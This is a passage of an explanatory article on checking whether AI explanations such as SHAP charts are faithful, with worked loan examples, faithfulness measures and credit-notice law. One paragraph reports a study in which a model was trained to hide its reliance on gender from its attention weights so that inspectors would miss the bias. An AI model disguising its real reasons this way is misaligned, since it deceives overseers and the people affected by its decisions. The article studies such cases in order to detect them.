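# Checking that explanations of AI models are faithful, and testing them with users

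## Faithful and plausible explanations, and how SHAP values work

A machine-learning model uses a rule fitted to data to turn inputs into an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a passage of text. The rule may contain anywhere from a few numbers to many billions, and for most large models nobody can read it directly. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain what such models do in terms people can follow. Its intended audience includes doctors, judges and bank staff, some of whom will act on the explanations.

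Many explanations are claims about features, which are the separate inputs to a model, such as an applicant's income or one word in a text. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation. A rationale is a set of features offered as the reasons for an output, without numbers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, uses the word for snippets that support an output, such as the phrases in a film review that justify calling it favourable. Language models can also give another kind of explanation by writing out reasons for their own answers in ordinary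 prose.

All of these can mislead a reader who has no independent view of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its standard way of stating the problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the reasoning behind the model's output. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers kept conflating them and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge may be worst off when the explanation is convincing but unfaithful.

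Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation of a complex model could be perfectly faithful, since a readable explanation has to leave things out. They called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers have since proposed many measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that these measures differ in what they require of an explanation.

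### How SHAP values divide an output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature attribution method based on a result from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the model's output as the earnings.

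A small loan model shows why the division takes some thought. Suppose a lender scores the risk of each applicant from three yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not: high debt (D), late payments (L) and an address in a certain postcode (P). The rule is

score = 10 + 20D + 40DL.

The lender records the postcode, but the rule doesn't use it. Late payments raise the score only for applicants who also have high debt. An applicant with all three features set scores 70. The reference applicant, who has none of them set, scores 10. The explanation has to account for the 60-point difference.

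Twenty of those points come from debt alone. The other 40 appear only when debt and late payments occur together, so examining each feature separately cannot show how to divide them. Shapley's procedure starts from the reference and switches the features on one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

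| Order of adding features | Points from D | Points from L | Points from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, P | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| D, P, L | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| P, D, L | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| L, D, P | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| L, P, D | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| P, L, D | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **40** | **20** | **0** |

The 40 shared points go to debt or late payments, whichever comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 20 of these points on average. The SHAP values are 40 for debt, 20 for late payments and 0 for postcode, which add up to the 60-point difference.

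The general formula does the same thing without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, F is the set of all features, and S runs over every group of features that leaves i out. The term v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the square bracket holds the change that i makes when it joins that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. For debt, the four groups are the empty one, late payments alone, postcode alone, and both together, which gives

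(1/3 × 20) + (1/6 × 60) + (1/6 × 20) + (1/3 × 60) = 40.

Lundberg and Lee prefer this division to others because of a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires the attributions plus a base value to equal the model's output, as in 10 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 70 here. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

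The theorem takes v as given, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates it with that assumption made explicit and notes that the choice of v has its own consequences. A real model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the missing value has to be replaced, and different reference data can produce different SHAP values for the same applicant. In the loan example, the replacement values come from a single reference applicant whose three features are all zero.

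### One chart, two models

The loan model is simple enough to show every combination of faithfulness and plausibility. A second, hypothetical model from the same lender uses the rule score = 10 + 60P, so it depends only on postcode. The same applicant scores 70 on this model too, and the same reference scores 10. A loan officer who cannot see either rule reads two charts. One gives debt 40 points, late payments 20 and postcode 0. The other gives postcode all 60.

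| | Chart A: debt 40, late payments 20, postcode 0 | Chart B: postcode 60, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 10 + 20D + 40DL | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
| Model 2: 10 + 60P | Unfaithful but plausible | Faithful but implausible |

The officer finds chart A sensible and chart B alarming, whichever model each is attached to, because plausibility depends on the chart and its reader. The officer can't judge whether either chart is faithful, because that depends on how well the chart matches the model, and the officer sees the model only through the chart.

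Chart B is correct for the second model, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, describes a clinical example in which a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap (an image overlay that marks the regions behind an output) would highlight that background text. It would score badly against a radiologist's outline of the tumour, even though it correctly showed what the classifier used. Nauta and colleagues connect such cases with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". A model that has learned nonsensical relations from flawed data has nonsensical reasons for its outputs, and readers may blame the explanation when it shows them.

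Chart A next to the second model is the dangerous combination in the table, and people can produce this kind of mismatch on purpose. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an experiment with attention weights, numbers inside a language model that readers often take as a guide to which words mattered. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender for its output. Anyone inspecting the weights would have thought the model had no gender bias.

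Lyu and colleagues also describe an extreme case of each property. A complete copy of a model's internal numbers would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. A developer could instead ask users which features they would use, and present those answers as the explanation. Users would find it entirely convincing, even though it had no connection with the model.

### Why agreement with experts measures plausibility

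That second extreme is worryingly similar to a standard way of evaluating explanations. Researchers ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify the right answer, then score an explanation by how well it matches those marks. DeYoung and colleagues describe the usual calculation for text. The score is the number of words marked by both the person and the explanation, divided by the number marked by at least one of them. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If a person marks eight words and the explanation marks six, with five in common, the score is 5/9, or about 0.56, which is a match. For explanations that give every word its own score, DeYoung and colleagues check whether the words people marked rank near the top.

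DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales assesses plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the same words. The loan example shows why, since the officer's opinion of what should matter stays the same when the lender swaps one model for the other. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) extends the point to measures that compare an explanation with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model.

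Greater expertise in lending, cardiology or film reviews does not help, because it is knowledge of the subject rather than the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An exception is when researchers construct the data so that only one set of features can produce the right answer. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, counts comparing an explanation with those features as a test of faithfulness, on the assumption that an accurate model has learned the intended rule.

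Lundberg and Lee's evidence for SHAP included a comparison with human judgement. They told 52 people a story in which three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5, and participants had to split the credit. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0. Participants' answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with two earlier attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. Because participants knew the complete rule, their answers help show whether people consider Shapley's way of sharing credit fair, but not whether the SHAP values for an opaque model are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that blur the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

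Researchers often judge explanations by eye. One in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed supported their method only with individual examples that looked reasonable. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review of 61 studies, qualitative assessment was the most common evaluation (27 studies), followed by expert or clinician review (12). Eight studies used some quantitative evaluation, none of which met the review's definition of formal faithfulness testing.

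A recent cardiology paper provides an example of this inference. In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) trained models to detect an abnormal increase in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber from measurements of 11,692 electrocardiograms (ECGs). Their best model separated affected from normal recordings almost perfectly. They then computed SHAP values. For two of their three sets of measurements, the highest-ranked measurements mostly reflected the changes in the T wave and ST segment that cardiologists associate with the condition. They call this alignment "reassuring" and write that the SHAP analysis offers insights that "validate our models' decision-making processes".

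The SHAP values may well be right, since Zhou and colleagues used an exact algorithm for models made of decision trees. But their match with cardiology is not evidence that they are, because a faulty calculation that happened to rank T-wave measurements highest would have matched just as well. It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the explanation. Zhou and colleagues took familiar features as confirmation of the model, and when the highest-ranked feature in the third set came from a lead that the paper says clinicians often overlook, they suggested that the lead may have unrecognised diagnostic value.

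Even the weaker conclusion, that the model has learned sound medicine, needs care. According to the paper's limitations section, cardiologists assigned the diagnostic labels from the ECGs, without confirmation by ultrasound. A model that learns to reproduce their readings of ECGs will tend to weight what cardiologists look at, whether or not the patient's heart is enlarged.

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) are more cautious with the same kind of material in *Explainability in action*. They compare five explanation methods on four healthcare datasets and score individual explanations with explicit measures, including fidelity to the model. They report overall feature rankings only as description.

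### The case against plausibility as a goal

The problem described so far is that people measure plausibility and report it as faithfulness. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further. They argue that developers should not select or tune explanation methods for plausibility at all, even when they label it correctly, and even if the explanations are already reasonably faithful, which they assume for the sake of argument. The practice they criticize is common. Of the 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that used at least one quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other property.

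Jin and colleagues worry most about what they call misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong outputs. Every model makes mistakes, and if a developer leaves the model as it is and picks the explanation method whose results look most convincing, the explanations of those mistakes become more convincing too. Jin and colleagues accept that training the model itself to use the features that people use may produce a better model. But this doesn't make the explanation method any better at revealing what the model does.

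They also consider people and models working together, assuming that a user either accepts the model's answer or gives their own, and is more likely to accept it when the explanation is more plausible. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the pair can never outperform the better of the two alone. For example, suppose the model is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor accepts half of the model's answers, regardless of whether they are right, the doctor will be right 75% of the time, the average of the two. But if explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong, so that the doctor accepts 90% of its correct answers and only 40% of its wrong ones, the figure rises to 86%.

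Jin and colleagues concede that real users do more than accept or refuse. Their condition can also be met by unfaithful explanations, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, yet every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasons. Jin and colleagues need their opening assumption of faithfulness because an explanation can help users without being faithful.

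Jin and colleagues read their data as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept a model's suggestions, though the data are weaker than their argument. In one analysis, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a heatmap. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 where the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 where it did not. But surgeons who already agreed with the model may have rated its heatmap higher for that reason. The study did not record whether surgeons accepted the suggestion or reached the same answer themselves.

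The other analysis covers 16 explanation methods on a brain-tumour task. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger percentage of misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition, because a misleading explanation has to be plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues say they had too few methods to test whether the pattern holds among the faithful ones.

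### What plausibility is good for

Several evaluation frameworks still include plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it because it makes explanations easier to accept and to interpret. Jin and colleagues worry about that acceptance, so the case for plausibility has to rest on easier interpretation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) develops this second reason, arguing that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible, because people make sense of new information by fitting it to what they know.

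Jin and colleagues give a counterexample to the last link. A model identifies a bee in a photograph, but the heatmap highlights a flower. The heatmap is confusing on its own, but a caption stating that the model relied on the flower lets the reader understand what happened and see that this is a poor way to recognise a bee. The caption makes the explanation clear even though the model's reason is still implausible. This seems right, and it suggests that much of what people want from plausibility is clarity, which a developer can improve without changing the explanation's content.

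A better defence is that an implausible explanation can reveal a fault worth finding, in either the model or the explanation. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, with an explanation that credits "the" and "a" over "awesome" and "great". Either the model really depends on those empty words, perhaps because of an accident in its training data, or the explanation is unfaithful. The highlighted words alone don't show which is true. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* calls for rating how well an explanation fits a clinician's thinking on the case at hand, because an explanation can challenge the clinician's view as well as reinforce it.

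Used this way, a plausibility rating can justify starting an investigation but not skipping one, even if the rating is high. Jin and colleagues themselves accept using plausibility to catch biased features or wrong outputs, provided someone has shown that it tracks them. The evidence so far is modest. Their earlier work on 16 explanation methods for grading brain tumours found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions.

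People also have to be able to use an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, participants strongly supported SHAP charts, and many liked them because they fitted clinical experience. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but a short explanation of the chart fixed this. Another was pleased to see a blood marker ranked first, since that "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This reaction is a harder problem, because an inaccurate chart of the model that ranked the same marker first would have pleased them just as much.

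## Deciding what the explanation claims before testing it

To tell whether a chart is accurate, a tester has to compare it with the model, which requires a definite claim to check. "These features mattered" is too vague. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, separates three things that claim can mean.

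An explanation's claim can be numerical. If a chart gives late payments 30 points, then removing the late payments should lower the score by 30. Shanklin and colleagues call this correspondence. The claim can also be one of dependence, meaning that the output would change if the named features did. Or it can be one of sufficiency, meaning that the model would give much the same output from those features alone. A rationale has no numbers, so its claim can only be one of dependence or sufficiency. A feature attribution can carry any of the three claims, because people often treat its highest-ranked features as a rationale.

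### Two measures that can disagree

DeYoung and colleagues introduced a measure for each of the claims that a rationale can make:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{R})$$

Here x is the input, R is the rationale, and s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it chose. x∖R is the input without the features in R, and x_R is the input with only those features. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the features in R are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when all the other features are removed, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

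DeYoung and colleagues worked with text and simply deleted words. For a loan model, "removing" a feature means setting it to its reference value.

Suppose a lender has two records of the same debt from different credit bureaus. Its model starts at 10 points, adds 60 if either debt record is present, and adds 30 for a late payment. An applicant with all three entries scores 100, and the reference applicant, who has none, scores 10.

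| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One debt record | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| The late payment | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Both debt records | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| One debt record and the late payment | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

If the explanation can name only one feature, the late payment ranks highest on comprehensiveness and a debt record ranks highest on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because removing one debt record doesn't change the score while the other remains, yet a single debt record is enough to raise the score from 10 to 70. The rankings still differ if the explanation can name two features. The two debt records then rank highest on comprehensiveness, while one debt record with the late payment ranks highest on sufficiency.

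The claim also has to specify which output it concerns, because an input can affect the score without changing the decision. Suppose this lender refuses anyone who scores above 60. Removing the late payment lowers the score to 70, so the lender still refuses the applicant.

SHAP values don't resolve the disagreement. In this model each of the three entries has a SHAP value of 30, because the 60 points for debt go to whichever debt record comes first in the order, and each comes first in half of the possible orders. A rule that names the top feature would have to break a three-way tie. The values correctly predict the fall in score from removing the late payment (30) or both debt records (60). They wrongly predict a fall of 30 from removing one debt record, which leaves the score at 100. The same chart can therefore pass or fail a test of correspondence, depending on which changes the tester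 tries. A measure called infidelity averages the squares of these prediction errors, so its result also depends on which changes are tried.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a different attribution first. Their example compares three attributions for one input to a model with four yes-or-no features. The model is well behaved, in that switching on a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such disagreement is possible, but not how often it happens with real models.

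### The choices inside a measure

Some researchers have reacted to disagreements like these with pessimism. One group that Shanklin and colleagues quote concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another doubted that faithfulness was a sensible goal for a certain family of neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues think the measures are answering different questions. They write each measure in a common form:

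$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,[\ell(\omega)]$$

In the formula, e is the explanation, and the test's designer chooses three parts. The comparisons, drawn from ν, are the changed inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment, ℓ, determines which of the model's responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness, for instance, compares the model's score on the original input with its score when the named features are removed, and a large fall is favourable. Sufficiency compares the original score with the score when only the named features are kept, and a small fall is favourable. Deletion curves use the same test as comprehensiveness, but remove features in order of rank and average the result over many comparisons. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features with reference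 values, then calculates the correlation between the fall in score for each set and the sum of that set's attributions.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They argue that the measures disagree because faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, rather than because researchers hold rival ideas of it or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but the requirement leaves open what the explanation claims, and each measure fills that in differently. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a 2021 paper.

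One of their arguments is that all eight measures evaluate explanations by the same standard, the model's scores on the original and changed inputs. This is partly a result of how they chose the measures, because their framework covers only tests that run a fixed model on changed inputs and leaves out tests that retrain the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would also not accept the shared standard.

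Their other argument is stronger and does not depend on the framework. Only a claim can be accurate, and a list of features doesn't specify one. The words "debt record" on a notice could mean that the refusal depended on that record or that the record was enough for a refusal. In the example above, only the second is true.

If they are right, a developer whose measures conflict has to decide which claim the explanation makes in the setting where people will use it, rather than look for the most accurate measure. Shanklin and colleagues suggest three kinds of grounds for this decision. Explanatory grounds come from the form of the explanation and the thing it explains, institutional grounds from the rules about what it must disclose, and normative grounds from the purposes of that disclosure. They apply these to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

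### What US law requires of a credit denial notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. Regulation B puts this requirement into effect. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

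This requirement puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The lender has to give the real reason, such as the CFPB's example of "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help.

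Lenders may choose their own method of picking reasons, and the interpretation describes two acceptable ones. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Both methods rely on each factor having its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. Neither covers cases where two factors raise the risk only in combination, which is common in machine-learning models.

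In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It issued a second circular on the notices in 2023. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back its own enforcement. It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

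The withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, so the duty to be accurate still stands. A larger change in 2026 did not remove that duty either. On April 22 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that four organisations are challenging the rule in a federal court in Washington but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027.

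The 2026 rule left both the notices and the ban on intentional discrimination in place. When Congress extended the Act in 1976, a Senate report argued that requiring lenders to explain their decisions would make them less inclined to discriminate. That works only if the explanation is faithful, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of race and cite a short credit history. The notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

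### How Wells Fargo researchers pick the reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives in a notice when it uses a machine-learning model. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off. To explain a refusal, the bank picks a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference among the input features. This difference is normally measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.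 The bank gives the features with the largest contributions as the reasons for the refusal.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with a cut-off of 25%. One applicant had an estimated default probability of 29.4%, against 1.6% for the reference, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. A short credit history accounted for 59% of the gap, recent credit inquiries for 36%, and balances and the use of existing credit for the rest. A notice with two reasons would therefore name credit history and inquiries.

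Before calculating these figures, they combined features that carry similar information, such as two counts of credit inquiries over different periods, into a single factor. Switching closely related features separately can create applicants unlike any in the data, for whom the model may be unreliable. Grouping also affects what a notice would list. For a second applicant, who had overdue accounts, three of the four largest contributions came from different measures of overdue debt. Combined into a single factor, these measures accounted for 76% of the gap, which left room on the notice for other factors.

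The procedure selects reasons but does not test them, so Shanklin and colleagues work out which measure of faithfulness would select the same ones. This measure replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. For each group, it records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group contains. It then calculates the correlation between the two. If the groups are weighted as Shapley's formula implies, the measure ranks notices of a given length exactly as the procedure does. A bank could not use a high correlation as independent evidence for the notice, because the procedure always picks the notice with the highest correlation.

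The measure still helps show what the bank would have to defend. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of its choices, the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together. They leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to future work.

### The choice of reference

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be tied to the standard for approval, preferably close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who passed. One of the two methods in the official interpretation uses people who only just passed. It is also more useful for an applicant who wants to qualify next time to know how they missed the standard than how they differ from an excellent customer.

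The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its worked example uses a much stronger profile, the 75th percentile of each feature. In the published figures, the cut-off of 25% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.10, and the first applicant was at −0.88, so they missed approval by about 0.22. The explanation divides up the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the stronger profile. About 93% of that gap is the distance between a barely acceptable applicant and a very good one.

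Two things weaken the case for a reference near the cut-off. The official interpretation permits such a reference but doesn't favour it, since its second method uses the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused. Nair and colleagues also raise practical difficulties with using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. The bank can only estimate where that boundary lies, and a reference that changes from one applicant to the next may be hard to explain to customers. Comparing everyone with the average of applicants who narrowly passed would avoid a changing reference, though it might not suit an applicant whose record looks very different from theirs.

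### Reasons that act together

Shanklin and colleagues find no such answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Shapley's formula splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

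Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice. If the credit use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no cause to check it. This counts against the procedure, because one purpose of a notice is to help people find errors.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency show that the disagreement is about what the notice claims. The procedure's notice, which lists missed payments and inquiries, has a comprehensiveness of 5.5 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 4 (lower is better). A notice listing missed payments and credit use would have a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 6.5. The procedure therefore chose the better notice if the claim is that the reasons suffice, but the worse one if the claim is that the score depends on them.

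Shanklin and colleagues reject the general rule of ranking factors by how much the score would fall if each one were corrected alone. The rule fails, they argue, in the opposite case, where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the duplicate debt records. Correcting one record changes nothing, so the rule would give neither any weight, although debt is the largest part of the score. Shapley's formula at least gives each record 30 points.

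They leave the question open. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is a reasonable aim if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. But the regulation does not define the term that way, and the notice doesn't report shares. A bank that uses the procedure still has to argue for this reading. The same question applies to other lending tools, and FinRegLab, a research organisation, has tested some of them against different criteria.

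Disclosing the data would help applicants find and correct errors, whatever the answer to the question. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, an amended Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it. The applicant in the example could then find the wrong figure for credit use even though the notice left it out, but could not learn from the data alone which figure mattered to the decision.

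### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

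On February 27, 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Like the American rule, this requires the explanation to match what the system did. The description must also be concise and intelligible, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the customer's value on each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the company's account. Under the ruling, the company must explain its procedure but need not disclose the algorithm, and a court or authority can review disputes over trade secrets in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer may therefore receive an explanation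 without the means to test it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about someone on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It is less clear whether the regulation also postponed the right to an explanation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to Article 86.

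### Matching the claim to the question

Neither the American nor the European rules determine which of the three claims an explanation makes, so a developer can start from what its users want to find out. Each question below calls for a different comparison, and the reference should also suit the question.

| What the user wants to know | Claim to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| How much would my score change if this entry changed? | The numbers predict score changes | The change the explanation predicts and the change in the model's score |
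| Which entry should I check for a mistake? | The output depends on the named features | The output with and without each named feature, alone and together with any duplicates |
| Were these reasons enough for a refusal? | The named features suffice | The decision on the full application and the decision with all other features at their reference values |
| Can I ignore everything the explanation leaves out? | The named features suffice, whatever the others are | The output before and after varying the other features |
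| What separates me from someone the bank approved? | The output depends on the named differences | The applicant's score before and after replacing those features with the values of someone who narrowly passed |

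## Checking how the SHAP values were computed

Before testing an explanation against the model, a developer needs to know that the SHAP values were computed as intended. A SHAP chart rarely shows the settings behind it, and it looks just as tidy when those settings are unsuitable. The checks below are ordered roughly from least effort to most. They can confirm that the values are correct for the chosen settings, but even correct values don't answer every question about a model.

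### Which output the values explain

A model can express risk as a probability or in log-odds, and SHAP values can divide up either one. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its tool for decision-tree models explains the model's raw output by default. For a yes-or-no question, the raw output is in log-odds with XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs that combine many small trees. With a scikit-learn random forest, it is a probability, and the tool returns a separate set of values for each class.

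A reader who mistakes log-odds for percentage points will misjudge the features' effects. Suppose the base value is −2 and two features each add 1, for a total of 0. The applicant's probability rises from about 12% to 27% with the first feature, then to 50% with the second. The second increase is about 1.5 times the first, although the two SHAP values are equal.

A chart labelled "probability" fails this check if its total is below 0 or above 1. If late payments appear to lower the risk of default, someone may have plotted the values for the opposite class. Even if the total looks correct, the values may have been converted from log-odds. For example, the probability option in an older software wrapper, Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer* module, only approximately rescales the log-odds values.

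What counts as one feature also matters. Developers often turn a category such as marital status into several yes-or-no columns before training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, warn that computing SHAP values for each column splits one feature into several and may lead the software to test the model on impossible people, such as someone both married and single. They instead keep the category whole and convert it into columns only inside the model.

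### Which reference data

The SHAP library calls the reference data the "background" and takes the values of absent features from it. For tree models, its documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random rows. For other models, it suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a summary of the data for larger ones.

The choice of reference applicant can reverse a ranking. The first loan model above used the rule 10 + 20D + 40DL. Compared with a reference applicant who had neither high debt nor late payments, debt got 40 points and late payments got 20. If the reference applicant has high debt, the reference score is 30. Late payments then get all 40 points of the difference and debt gets none, because both applicants have high debt. Both charts are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people.

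A quick way to catch a mistake here is to compare the base value with the model's average output on the reference data. For most versions of SHAP, the two should be equal. If a chart is labelled as comparing an applicant with the average customer, but its base value is the score of an applicant with every feature set to zero, the label or the calculation is wrong.

### Which rule for absent features

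Choosing the reference data does not settle how to use them. Three common rules define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present, in different ways:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=f(x_S,r_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

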